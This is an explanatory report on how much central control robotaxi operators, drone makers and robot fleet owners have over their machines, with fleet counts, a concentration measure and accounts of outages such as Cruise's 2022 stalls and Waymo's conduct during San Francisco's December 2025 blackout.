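Five of the companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox) wrote that their remote staff do not drive the cars. Waymo wrote the same, except for its stopped cars. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, Waymo's American response team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. Waymo doesn't call this remote driving, although a remote worker makes the car move. As of February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training.

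Tesla's remote staff have much more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can send commands to nudge a car forward or backward, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its software grants them access, and they can't drive faster than 10 miles per hour. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a slightly stricter rule that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that staff can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

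At 10 miles per hour, a car covers about 4.5 meters a second. This speed limit rules out high-speed driving by remote control, but a car moving that fast can still injure a pedestrian or block an intersection. Tesla did not say how long the network delay is, how often its staff take over, or whether an ordinary update could raise the speed limit.

Waymo wrote that "other U.S. and Chinese companies" use remote driving. Because Waymo competes with these companies, its statement is weak evidence of what their systems can do.

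A remote agent can also move a car without driving it. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to pull over to the curb, according to the NTSB. The car did its own steering and braking. Agents can move a car this way whenever its software finds the suggested path safe. That safety check still protects people in the way, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending the car to a bad destination.

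California now requires companies to have some power of this kind. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company with driverless cars on public roads to staff an emergency telephone line and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars on the road and be able to immobilize a car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A company whose cars only received advice might still comply if they reliably followed directions to pull over, as a car did in Santa Monica.

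### Changing the behavior of every car

A safety recall of a driverless fleet can be just a software update. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On December 10, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The NTSB, which gives that figure, doesn't specify whether Waymo sent the update over the air or installed it at its depots, though an over-the-air update seems likely for a fleet of that size. Either way, a single software change alters how thousands of cars behave.

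California's rules assume that companies will keep this ability. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it will update its driving software whenever safety or a change in traffic law requires it. When customers buy or lease driverless cars, the company may not let the cars drive themselves on public roads until they have the latest approved updates. To enforce this, the company presumably needs a way to disable automated driving in cars it no longer owns.

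An update can reach every car and still not produce the behavior the company wanted. The Austin incident came a month after the school-bus recall, although the NTSB doesn't state whether that car already had the new software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on March 25. Similarly, the June recall followed several cases of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites, and in November three more cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco.

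Telling cars where they may not go is a simpler command and seems to work more reliably. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited the three cars in the construction area and another that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which in its regulations means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits for an investigation to finish before restricting operations.

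The order applied only to California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It had also paused freeway rides nationwide in May, after similar incidents, and gradually resumed them from late July.

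Waymo can therefore withdraw a single permission from its cars in four states while the rest of the service continues. The news reports don't explain how it does this. Changing which roads the routing software may use would probably be enough, without changing how the cars drive. The pauses don't show how many Waymo employees could order one, how many would have to approve it, or how quickly it reaches every car.

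A company can also shrink its whole service for operational reasons. Zoox wrote that it watches how busy its remote staff are and, if they can't keep up, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another center.

### Ordering cars out of an emergency area

Section 38751 also lets outside officials trigger a fleet-wide command by issuing an emergency closure, which companies must relay to their fleets within two minutes. Since July 1, 2026, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders have been able to send a company a closure message that identifies an area by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. The message must include the closure's duration, which officials can extend.

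The two-minute limit applies only to the company's duty to "issue direction to its fleet". The statute sets no deadline for the last car to leave. After complaints that an earlier draft of the state's regulations went further than the statute, the California DMV rewrote its definition to match, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The DMV's public announcement is worded more strongly. It requires any car already inside the area to leave and bars others from entering. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate this, even if the company issued its direction within two minutes.

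A company could hardly comply within two minutes if its cars had only on-board control and no link to a center. Officials send their message to the company, not to the cars, so someone or something at the company has to turn an address into an area on the map and send an order to every car that is inside the area or might drive into it. The state's permit rules accordingly require a communication link and continuous monitoring of each driverless car, over a network with built-in backups.

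The law makes this power a condition for operating driverless cars in California. Waymo had already used it to pause freeway rides nationwide before the law took effect. A company worried about someone capturing its fleet platform could add safeguards to the command that clears an area, but it could not remove the command.

An order to leave is also of little use if the car can't move. On July 4, 2026, three days after the rule took effect, several Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco until their batteries died. Tow trucks had to remove them, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*.

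The statute allows officials to use "commonly available communication methods" and doesn't specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. Companies have some room to set up their own checks, because they get 30 business days to tell an official how to send messages. If those checks were weak, a forged message could keep a company's cars out of a neighborhood. It couldn't directly send cars into one, although closing enough streets might push them onto those still open.

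## What drone makers' and drone operators' systems can command

Waymo both writes the software for its cars and runs the service. With commercial drones, different organizations often do these two jobs. A power company or police department that buys drones from DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, decides where its own aircraft fly. DJI writes the firmware (the software built into the aircraft), requires owners to activate their drones and supplies the map of zones they should avoid. A customer can command only the drones linked to its account, but a change by DJI could affect every drone that accepts its software or maps.

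DJI's manuals cover the customer's powers in much more detail than DJI's own. The best evidence of DJI's powers comes from the occasions when the company has used them.

### What a customer can do through FlightHub 2

FlightHub 2 is DJI's platform for managing drones. It runs in the cloud, though DJI also sells an on-premises version. Many customers pair it with a dock, a weatherproof box where a drone lands and charges between flights.

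DJI (2025) describes flights that require no one at the site in its manual for the Dock 3 and the Matrice 4D drone. A user draws a route and schedules the task. The dock checks the wind, rain, temperature and state of the equipment, then opens its cover. The drone takes off, flies the route, returns, uploads its pictures and recharges. A drone can also take off from one dock and land in another less than 15 kilometers away.

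The user can also fly the drone directly. DJI (2024) introduced a control screen, the Virtual Cockpit, with one-touch takeoff, keyboard steering, a key that switches the drone to high speed, and an emergency stop. This is full remote driving, with far fewer restrictions than Tesla places on its remote staff. However, the live controls don't work during flights between two docks.

DJI (2025) says one operator can control several drones at once with a mouse and keyboard, but gives no maximum. Each dock holds one drone, which must wait at least 27 minutes between flights while its battery charges, according to DJI's *FAQ*. How many drones an account can fly therefore depends mostly on how many docks the customer has linked to it. In its manual, DJI also tells customers to divide up the airspace when flying several drones at once, to avoid collisions. A warehouse platform does that kind of coordination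 itself, whereas a person launching many DJI drones at once might have to plan it.

To take control of a drone from someone holding its handheld controller, a cloud user must send a request that appears on the controller's screen. Agreeing to it can limit that person's ability to intervene. According to DJI's developer page *Live Flight Controls/Remote Control* (2025), the joystick, return-home button and emergency-stop button on a Matrice 4 series controller stop working while the cloud user is in control, though the person can apparently withdraw consent through the app. On the older Mavic 3 Enterprise, the cloud user can operate only the camera and other equipment, and the person on the ground keeps flying.

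A dock often has nobody beside it to give or refuse consent. It does have a physical emergency-stop button, which halts the dock's moving parts and prevents a takeoff if the drone's motors aren't yet running. If the drone is already in the air when someone presses the button, it still finishes its task and then lands at an alternate site, according to another edition of the manual (DJI, 2025). The emergency-stop buttons on Omron's factory robot, by contrast, stop the robot itself.

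Customers can use the same platform to install firmware updates when they choose, though DJI decides what the updates contain. A user selects docks and drones from a list and updates them as a batch. Each drone must be in its dock with its battery more than half charged, and nobody can fly it until the update finishes or the user cancels it.

FlightHub 2 has also included an AI agent, Copilot, since April 2026. A user types or speaks a request, such as flying to a marked point and hovering there. According to DJI (2026), Copilot reads the drone's status, breaks the request into steps and carries them out. In August, DJI extended Copilot to planning whole routes. DJI (2026) says an operator must review eight items before the drone flies such a route, including airspace restrictions, obstacles and battery range. The April announcement mentions no similar review for simpler commands. The August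 update also lets customers set up workflows in which an alert immediately dispatches a drone.

Copilot is a commercial product in which an AI agent gives orders to working machines, something the warehouse research did not show. It acts on a person's request and presumably within that person's account. DJI's announcements don't specify how many drones Copilot can direct at once, or whether the software enforces the eight-item review or only tells operators to do it.

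### What a drone does when it loses contact

A drone can't simply stop where it is and wait for help, as a warehouse robot can, because hovering drains its battery. DJI's usual fallback is a return to the takeoff point, which the drone flies by itself. What triggers this depends on which part of the system has failed:

| What fails | What the Matrice 4D does |
|---|---|
| The control or video signal to the drone | Returns home, if the customer has chosen that setting |
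| The dock's network connection during a planned flight | Abandons the task and returns home |
| FlightHub 2 itself, while the control signal still works | Continues its current operation until a low battery sends it home |

Someone trying to recall drones from a hostile user might therefore do better to disconnect the docks than to shut down the platform. Disconnecting the docks should interrupt a planned flight, while a drone would continue on its route if FlightHub 2 crashed. Strong wind or a positioning fault can still prevent the drone from returning. A drone that has lost contact with its dock descends to 5 meters above the ground and hovers, then flies to the alternate landing site when its battery runs low. If the customer never set an alternate site, the drone may crash.

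The battery also limits what a remote user can order. A user can cancel the return that a low battery triggers, but the drone lands on its own once it has only enough charge left to descend. The user can steer it sideways as it descends but can't cancel the landing.

Flight-zone restrictions can work without a live connection too. DJI's system compares the position from the drone's own satellite receiver with a map of restricted zones, according to a Fortune (2015) report on the system's expansion. A drone that stays offline can't update its stored map, however, so it could miss a temporary restriction around a stadium or a wildfire.

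According to the 2025 manual, DJI surrounds a blocked zone with a buffer about 20 meters wide. A drone inside the buffer can take off and land in place or fly away from the zone, but not toward it. To enter the zone, a customer has to apply to DJI for an unlocking license and then load it through FlightHub 2. Customers can also draw their own no-fly areas.

Zone restrictions can override a drone's return home. A drone that enters an unlocked zone can't leave it again, so it can't get back to a takeoff point outside the zone. Zone data can therefore affect where a drone ends up even after everyone has lost contact with it. An attacker who could change the data would not need a live link to each drone, although the drones would first have to receive the altered map.

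### What DJI can change on drones it has sold

Before the first flight, customers must activate the aircraft for DJI's earlier Dock 2 through an app, with the controller connected to the internet, according to a copy of the manual filed with American regulators. Activation happens only once, so this requirement doesn't show that DJI could later switch the drone off.

In August 2017 DJI announced a mandatory firmware update for the Spark, a small consumer drone, and gave owners until September 1 to install it. If they had not updated both the aircraft and its battery by then, the Spark "will not be able to take off", according to the announcement in sUAS News' *DJI Spark owners must update firmware by 1st September 2017* (2017). DJI said it made the update mandatory for flight safety and reliability. Fortune (2017) contrasted this with companies such as Apple, whose products keep working when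 owners skip an update.

It is less clear how completely DJI carried out the threat. One owner reported flying normally on September 1 with old firmware and a phone in airplane mode. A single report proves little, but the ban may have depended on a message reaching the app, or on code only in a newer version. The announcement is good evidence that DJI was willing to ground customers' drones remotely and expected to be able to. It doesn't show that every outdated Spark stopped flying, or that DJI could have stopped one in midair.

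DJI can also use its flight-zone data to restrict where drones fly. The company began blocking flights around airports in 2013 and added zones after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes that these blocks were voluntary, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires only a warning.

On January 13, 2025, DJI dropped most of this blocking in the United States. It replaced its own zones with FAA data, and areas that had been restricted became "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot now gets an alert in the app and decides whether to continue. DJI (2025) said the change would put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", who are legally responsible for their flights. It had begun making the same change in Britain and several European Union countries in January 2024.

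The 2025 update changed the rules for most of DJI's consumer and business drones in the country, but each owner had to connect the app to the internet and click "Update". Owners who never did so presumably kept the old zones. DJI could probably add restrictions the same way, though owners would have less reason to accept them. With the Spark, DJI had put much more pressure on owners to update by setting a deadline and threatening to ground the aircraft.

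In both cases DJI changed the conditions under which a drone would fly, but neither case shows the company flying a customer's drone. New firmware could in principle go further, because firmware runs the motors and the obstacle avoidance. The cloud version of FlightHub 2 is another possible route, since it already carries commands for takeoff and steering. Whoever controlled its servers might be able to send such commands to many customers' docks. DJI's public documents don't describe what its own staff can do in FlightHub 2 or what would stop them. An audit of the current firmware could look for hidden commands but couldn't show what a later update might contain.

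### American limits on foreign drones

Worries about this kind of power have shaped American policy, although officials have said more about spying than about command. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize radio equipment before companies can sell it in the United States. Congress had required it to put DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, on its list of security risks by December 23, 2025, unless a national security agency decided otherwise, as the law firm Wiley explains in *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign Produced*. On December 22 the FCC went further and listed all foreign-made drones and foreign-made critical components, such as flight controllers, ground stations, batteries and motors.

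The FCC acted on a determination received from the executive branch a day earlier. The determination, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, cites "unauthorized surveillance, sensitive data exfiltration, supply chain vulnerabilities" and other threats. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it also calls drones "inherently dual-use", meaning that a commercial aircraft could serve as a military sensor or weapon. The FCC's notice (2025) repeats the argument that making drones in the United States would reduce the risk of direct attacks.

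These are reasons to worry about a class of products, and they don't describe a case in which a maker took over a customer's drone. The determination doesn't mention DJI or Autel, and it treats drones from allied countries the same as Chinese ones. If the main concern were that Beijing could order DJI to misuse its updates, a rule aimed at Chinese makers would have addressed it more directly. The broader rule makes more sense as a way to build an American drone industry, which the determination also presents as a security need because foreign suppliers might not be available in wartime.

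The listing also leaves DJI's existing reach mostly intact. Models the FCC had already authorized may still be sold and flown, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division. The Defense Department has exempted some drones and components for a year, including those on its own approved list. An October 2025 order lets the FCC ban further imports and sales of models it has already authorized, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), but such a ban would not remove drones that customers already own. DJI's products make up more than half of the American commercial drone market, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026).

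The Pentagon has separately listed DJI as a Chinese military company since October 2022. The listing bars the Defense Department from contracting with the company, and a ban on buying its products through third parties takes effect in 2027. DJI sued in 2024 and lost in a lower court, but on August 14, 2026, an appeals court sent the case back. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* that the appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The lower court erred by relying only on the unclassified record, so the government may have stronger unpublished evidence.

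DJI welcomed the decision and said it expects to "set the record straight". It says that it is not a military company, that it has condemned the use of its drones in combat and acted to prevent it, and that the Pentagon listed it without enough evidence or due process. These arguments have little bearing on the technical question of what DJI's systems can command, because a company with no military ties could still push a harmful update if a government compelled it to or an intruder got into its systems.

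### Flying many aircraft from one center

A dock 15 kilometers away is too far for a pilot to see, so the law may limit a drone operator's reach much more than the software does. DJI's manual tells users to keep the aircraft in sight unless local rules allow otherwise. In the United States, delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing fly beyond the pilot's sight under approvals the FAA grants to each company, and one pilot may oversee several aircraft.

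The FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, argues that it could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The proposal was published in August 2025, which gave the agency until December 7, 2026, to issue the final version. As of December 3, the White House office that reviews regulations was still examining the rule, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

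The main dispute is over whether a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position should have to yield to a drone in some circumstances, as the proposal would require. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January. A later report by Congress's audit office found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

As with Waymo's remote agents, the number of aircraft per pilot doesn't measure how many aircraft a central system can command. Ten pilots can work on the same system, so a limit on each pilot doesn't cap how many aircraft it can dispatch. A company that needed more pilots per aircraft would have more people who could notice a strange order, but the software sending the orders might be the same.

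Drone light shows are the clearest case of one computer directing thousands of aircraft. Shows in China have flown more than 10,000 drones at once. Designers usually plan every drone's path in advance, check that the paths stay apart, and load each path onto its drone before takeoff. During the show, the drones follow their paths using satellite positioning and a shared clock. The central computer gives the start signal, monitors for problems, and can typically order drones to land or return.

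A drone show therefore proves that one team can launch thousands of drones and have them follow a coordinated plan. It is much weaker evidence that someone could redirect them all in midflight, which would require new collision-free paths for every drone and a radio link that could deliver those paths in time. The drones also belong to one operator, who has charged them and laid them out on the same field. An intruder's best option would probably be to alter the flight paths before the team loads them, since each drone would then follow the altered plan without further orders.

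## How many machines answer to how few controllers

Amazon, which calls itself the world's largest operator of mobile robots, has about a million of them in more than 300 facilities. Waymo has only about 4,500 cars, but it may have more machines under a single command, because Amazon might direct its robots separately at each facility. An average Amazon facility has about 3,300 robots. Fleet size is therefore only a starting point for working out how many machines one controller can command.

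### From machines sold to machines commanded

Companies usually publish how many machines they have sold, shipped or deployed. Fewer are online, because some have worn out and others are off or have no network connection. The number that someone could command is smaller still, because a connected machine may not accept orders from a particular account.

That number also depends on the command. A robot has to be online to receive an order to stop or go somewhere, but a software update can wait on a server until the machine next connects. A maker could therefore update far more machines over a month than it could move in the next minute.

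The table gives recent totals for some of the largest fleets.

| Fleet | Sold or deployed | Date | Likely online | Who can command them | Does command cross sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouse robots | 1 million deployed | Mid-2025 | Unknown, probably most | Amazon | Unknown |
| Pudu service robots | Over 130,000 shipped | July 2026 | Unknown | Customers; sales figures don't show Pudu's own powers | Sales figures don't show this |
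| Waymo robotaxis | 4,488 recalled | November 2026 | Probably most | Waymo | Yes |
| Pony.ai robotaxis | 2,768 in fleet | September 30, 2026 | Probably most | Pony.ai, perhaps with partners | Unknown |
| WeRide vehicles | Over 1,800 in fleet | July 31, 2026 | Unknown | WeRide, perhaps with partners | Unknown |
| Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis | Total unknown; over 1,000 in Wuhan | Late 2024 | Unknown | Baidu | Unknown |
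| DJI drones | Total unknown; about 400,000 farm drones in use | End of 2024 | Few at any moment | Owners; DJI through firmware and maps | Yes, for firmware and maps |
| iRobot home robots | Over 50 million sold | 2025 | Unknown, far fewer than sold | Owners; iRobot through its servers and updates | Probably, for updates |

Amazon probably has more than a million working robots. The company told its sellers in *One million robots now operating in fulfillment centers* that more than a million were at work, whereas the figure in its earlier announcement of its millionth robot could have included retired ones. The total includes a ceiling-mounted machine called Blue Jay, so not all of the robots can drive around a building. The mobile ones need a link to their site's network to receive jobs, so most are probably online, but that doesn't mean anyone outside the building can reach them.

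Pudu, a Chinese company that makes cleaning and delivery robots, has a fleet spread over many more owners. Pudu Robotics (2026) reported shipping over 130,000 robots and a presence in more than 85 countries and regions. When the total was 120,000, the company had over 40,000 customers, or about three robots per customer, according to Gasgoo's *Pudu Robotics Closes Nearly 1 Billion Yuan Funding Round*. A stolen customer account would therefore usually give access to only a few robots, though chains that use them, such as Walmart and Carrefour, may have many more.

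Waymo's figure is closer to a count of machines the company can command, because it comes from safety recalls carried out through software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each of two November recalls appeared to cover the whole fleet. Waymo fixed one fault, in which cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, before it filed the notice. For the other, in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, the only remedy so far was the nationwide pause on freeway trips.

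Waymo's fleet has grown by nearly half since the school-bus recall in December 2025, and the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If it keeps its present system, it would add more than 15,000 cars without adding a control point.

The Chinese robotaxi fleets are harder to assess. Pony.ai's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give a target of 3,500 cars by the end of the year. The company is also negotiating to place more than 4,000 abroad, where it builds fleets jointly with partners. Products rose from 39.3 to 46.6 percent of Pony.ai's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of vehicle sales for such fleets, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). A partner that owns cars might dispatch them while Pony.ai keeps writing their driving software,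 so the same car could have more than one controller. WeRide's total, also from Huxiu, may include vehicles other than robotaxis.

Baidu's latest results give distance driven but no fleet size. Apollo Go drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter and had reached 30 cities by October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). At 150 to 300 kilometers per car per day, that distance would take roughly 1,200 to 2,500 cars. The older Wuhan figure, from Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), is consistent with this range but covers only one city.

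DJI says about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use at the end of 2024. That figure excludes its camera drones, which are presumably much more numerous. Most drones are switched off nearly all the time, so DJI could reach few of them at any given moment, but over several months it could offer new firmware or maps to far more.

The gap between the number of robots sold and the number a company can still control is probably widest for home robots. The American company iRobot began selling Roomba vacuum cleaners in 2002. Many have since worn out, and the early models had no internet connection. A single deal can transfer control of the rest. When iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, it planned to be taken over by its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea.

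### The effective number of controllers

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. The same calculation works for command over machines. If s_i is the share of all the machines that controller i commands, the effective number of controllers is

N = 1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

With ten controllers, N is 10 if their shares are equal and close to 1 if one of them has nearly all the machines. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two machines picked at random have the same controller.

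Take three fleets of 1,000,000, 100,000 and 11,000 machines. The first matches Amazon's fleet, the second is a little smaller than Pudu's total shipments, and the third is about the size of the four robotaxi fleets in the table combined. If each of the three has one controller, then

N = 1 / (0.900² + 0.090² + 0.0099²) ≈ 1.2

Two random machines would have the same controller 82 percent of the time.

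Now suppose the million robots work at 300 equal sites, each with its own controller. Each site has about 0.3 percent of all the machines, so

N = 1 / (300 × 0.0030² + 0.090² + 0.0099²) ≈ 92

The chance that two random machines have the same controller falls to about 1 percent. There are now 302 controllers, but N is much lower because one of them still controls the whole fleet of 100,000. If 40,000 customers each controlled an equal part of that fleet, N would rise to about 357.

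The machines are the same in all three cases, so the number of controllers depends on which layer of command one counts. Amazon's dispatch may be closer to the 300-site case and its software updates to the single-controller case, but the company hasn't published enough to confirm either.

The choice of layer matters less for Waymo. According to a Bloomberg breakdown cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo had at least 3,800 cars in September, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If every metropolitan area had its own controller, N would be only about 5, because those two areas have more than half the cars. (This estimate assumes 50 cars for each of the four smallest fleets, which are listed only as having "dozens.") N is 1 for the rule that keeps cars off freeways, because Waymo applied it nationwide.

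N is between 3.2 and 3.6 for the four robotaxi companies together, with one controller each. The exact value depends on how many cars Apollo Go has. Adding smaller fleets such as Zoox's would raise N slightly.

### The world's industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. That is five times Amazon's total, but the two totals cover mostly different machines. IFR defines an industrial robot as a programmable manipulator with at least three axes, usually an arm, which excludes the wheeled robots that carry Amazon's shelves.

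IFR counts robots but not their network links, so it is unknown how many of the five million have a connection outside their factory. Each percentage point would be 50,000 robots, about eleven times Waymo's fleet, so even a small connected share could be a large number of machines. But thousands of separate factories could control those robots, so there might still be no single controller with a large fleet.

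When industrial robots are added to the three-fleet example, N depends heavily on who controls them. If thousands of factories each control their own arms, and the three other fleets still have one controller each, N rises from 1.2 to about 37. If a few robot makers could push updates to most of the arms, N would be far lower at the update layer.

Professional service robots are a smaller group, but many move around and take jobs from a fleet platform. Companies sold almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026). Four years of sales at that rate would equal Amazon's fleet, but those robots would have many different makers and owners.

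### What the counts miss

A maker's market share is a poor guide to how many machines it controls. Pudu Robotics (2026) cites a Frost & Sullivan report that puts its share of the commercial service robot market at 23 percent of worldwide shipments and 25 percent of revenue. Applying the 23 percent to IFR's total would give about 57,000 robots in a year. That is almost half of all the robots Pudu has ever shipped, so the two reports presumably define the market differently. Even an accurate share would not show whether Pudu can send commands to a robot after selling it.

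A simple count also gives every machine equal weight. Amazon's Hercules robot can lift 1,250 pounds, but it works on a prepared warehouse floor and would probably be of little use elsewhere. A robotaxi can cross a city at traffic speed. A robot vacuum is light and rarely leaves its owner's home. If one robotaxi counts as much as 100 warehouse or service robots, N for the three fleets in the example rises from 1.2 to about 2.2, and the robotaxis make up half the weighted total. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and a different purpose would call for different weights. Someone who wanted to stop deliveries, for example, would care more about the warehouse robots than the robotaxis.

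N also doesn't measure absolute size. Three equal fleets of ten robots have the same N as three equal fleets of a million, so N is only useful alongside the totals.

### Shared cloud providers

Fleets with different owners may rent servers from the same cloud provider. iRobot, for example, has run its online services on Amazon's AWS. If all 302 controllers in the earlier example depended on one provider, a complete outage there could disrupt every fleet at once. Counted by what could fail together, N would fall from 92 to 1. In the case with one controller per fleet, N would fall only from 1.2 to 1, so a shared provider matters most for fleets that otherwise look independent. Large providers divide their servers into regions that can fail separately, so an N of 1 is the extreme case.

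A cloud provider that can cut off a fleet can't necessarily command it, because the customer's software normally decides where the robots go. But someone with deep access to the provider's systems might be able to alter that software or copy the keys it uses to sign its commands as genuine. A fleet owner can guard against this by keeping the keys elsewhere and having the machines reject anything without a valid signature. This is practical for updates, which are rare enough for a person to approve each one. It is harder for dispatch, because a busy platform sends orders automatically all day and needs constant access to its keys.

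Outsiders often can't tell which provider a fleet uses, so they can't calculate N at this layer. Shared ride-hailing apps are easier to identify. Waymo offers its rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber, according to Herger, and Apollo Go is testing cars in London with Uber and Lyft, according to 杨. If both services take bookings through Uber, someone who took control of Uber's system might be able to send false trip requests to cars from both companies.

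## What happened when fleets lost their central systems

No company would deliberately cut hundreds of robotaxis off from its operations center on busy streets to test how they respond, but faults and a blackout have come close to creating that test. The best-documented cases all involve robotaxis, partly because robotaxis stop in public, while a warehouse can stand still for an hour without anyone outside hearing about it.

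These incidents are poorly controlled experiments. The company usually keeps the logs, and outsiders often can't tell whether the cars lost their server, lost their network, or were just waiting for an answer from remote staff.

### Cruise in 2022

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was running driverless cars at night in San Francisco in 2022. On the evening of May 18, it lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the riders, or use the system that normally let them steer stopped cars to the side of the road.

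On June 28, nearly 60 Cruise cars stalled over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. As many as 20 of them blocked traffic in part of downtown, some in crosswalks. Near Golden Gate Park, another group boxed in a paratransit bus and two other drivers. One driver got out by driving over the median curb and estimated that the blockade lasted at least 15 minutes.

Cruise disputed part of this. A spokesperson said that the cars stuck on May 18 "were able to move over" using fallback systems, and that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over and turn on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem. She didn't answer questions about the cars that had stopped in traffic. Perhaps only some of the cars pulled over. An anonymous employee had written to a state regulator that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed tow trucks to recover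 them. The letter is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the two outages in the internal documents.

The cars could evidently still brake without the server. It is less clear why they didn't keep driving, since steering and collision avoidance ran on board. Cruise may have decided that a car nobody could monitor should not stay in service. California required a two-way link between each driverless car and a remote employee, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told WIRED that losing the link might violate Cruise's permits. A fleet can therefore depend on its central system because of a rule or a design choice, even when the cars can physically drive without it.

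Cruise lost its robotaxi permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it eventually shut down, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

### San Francisco's blackout in December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the requests piled up and some cars waited at intersections until someone replied.

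According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the fleet had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 PM the company began sending some cars back to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM the requests rose far above their usual level, and at 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service. It directed the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to depots in waves.

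Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops that fit California's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo points out that the total includes cars caught in ordinary congestion, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop, which is a fair objection to treating all 1,593 as failures. But the total also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

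San Francisco's own records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and stalled cars held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

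At about 2:20 PM, firefighters at the burning substation also found a Waymo in their way and had to move it. This was during hours that Waymo describes as free of notable problems. One car isn't enough to refute the company's account, but the city's emergency-management director told the March hearing that trouble with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. Waymo's managers said at the hearing that they hadn't cancelled trips right away because their protocol is to get riders to their destinations, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

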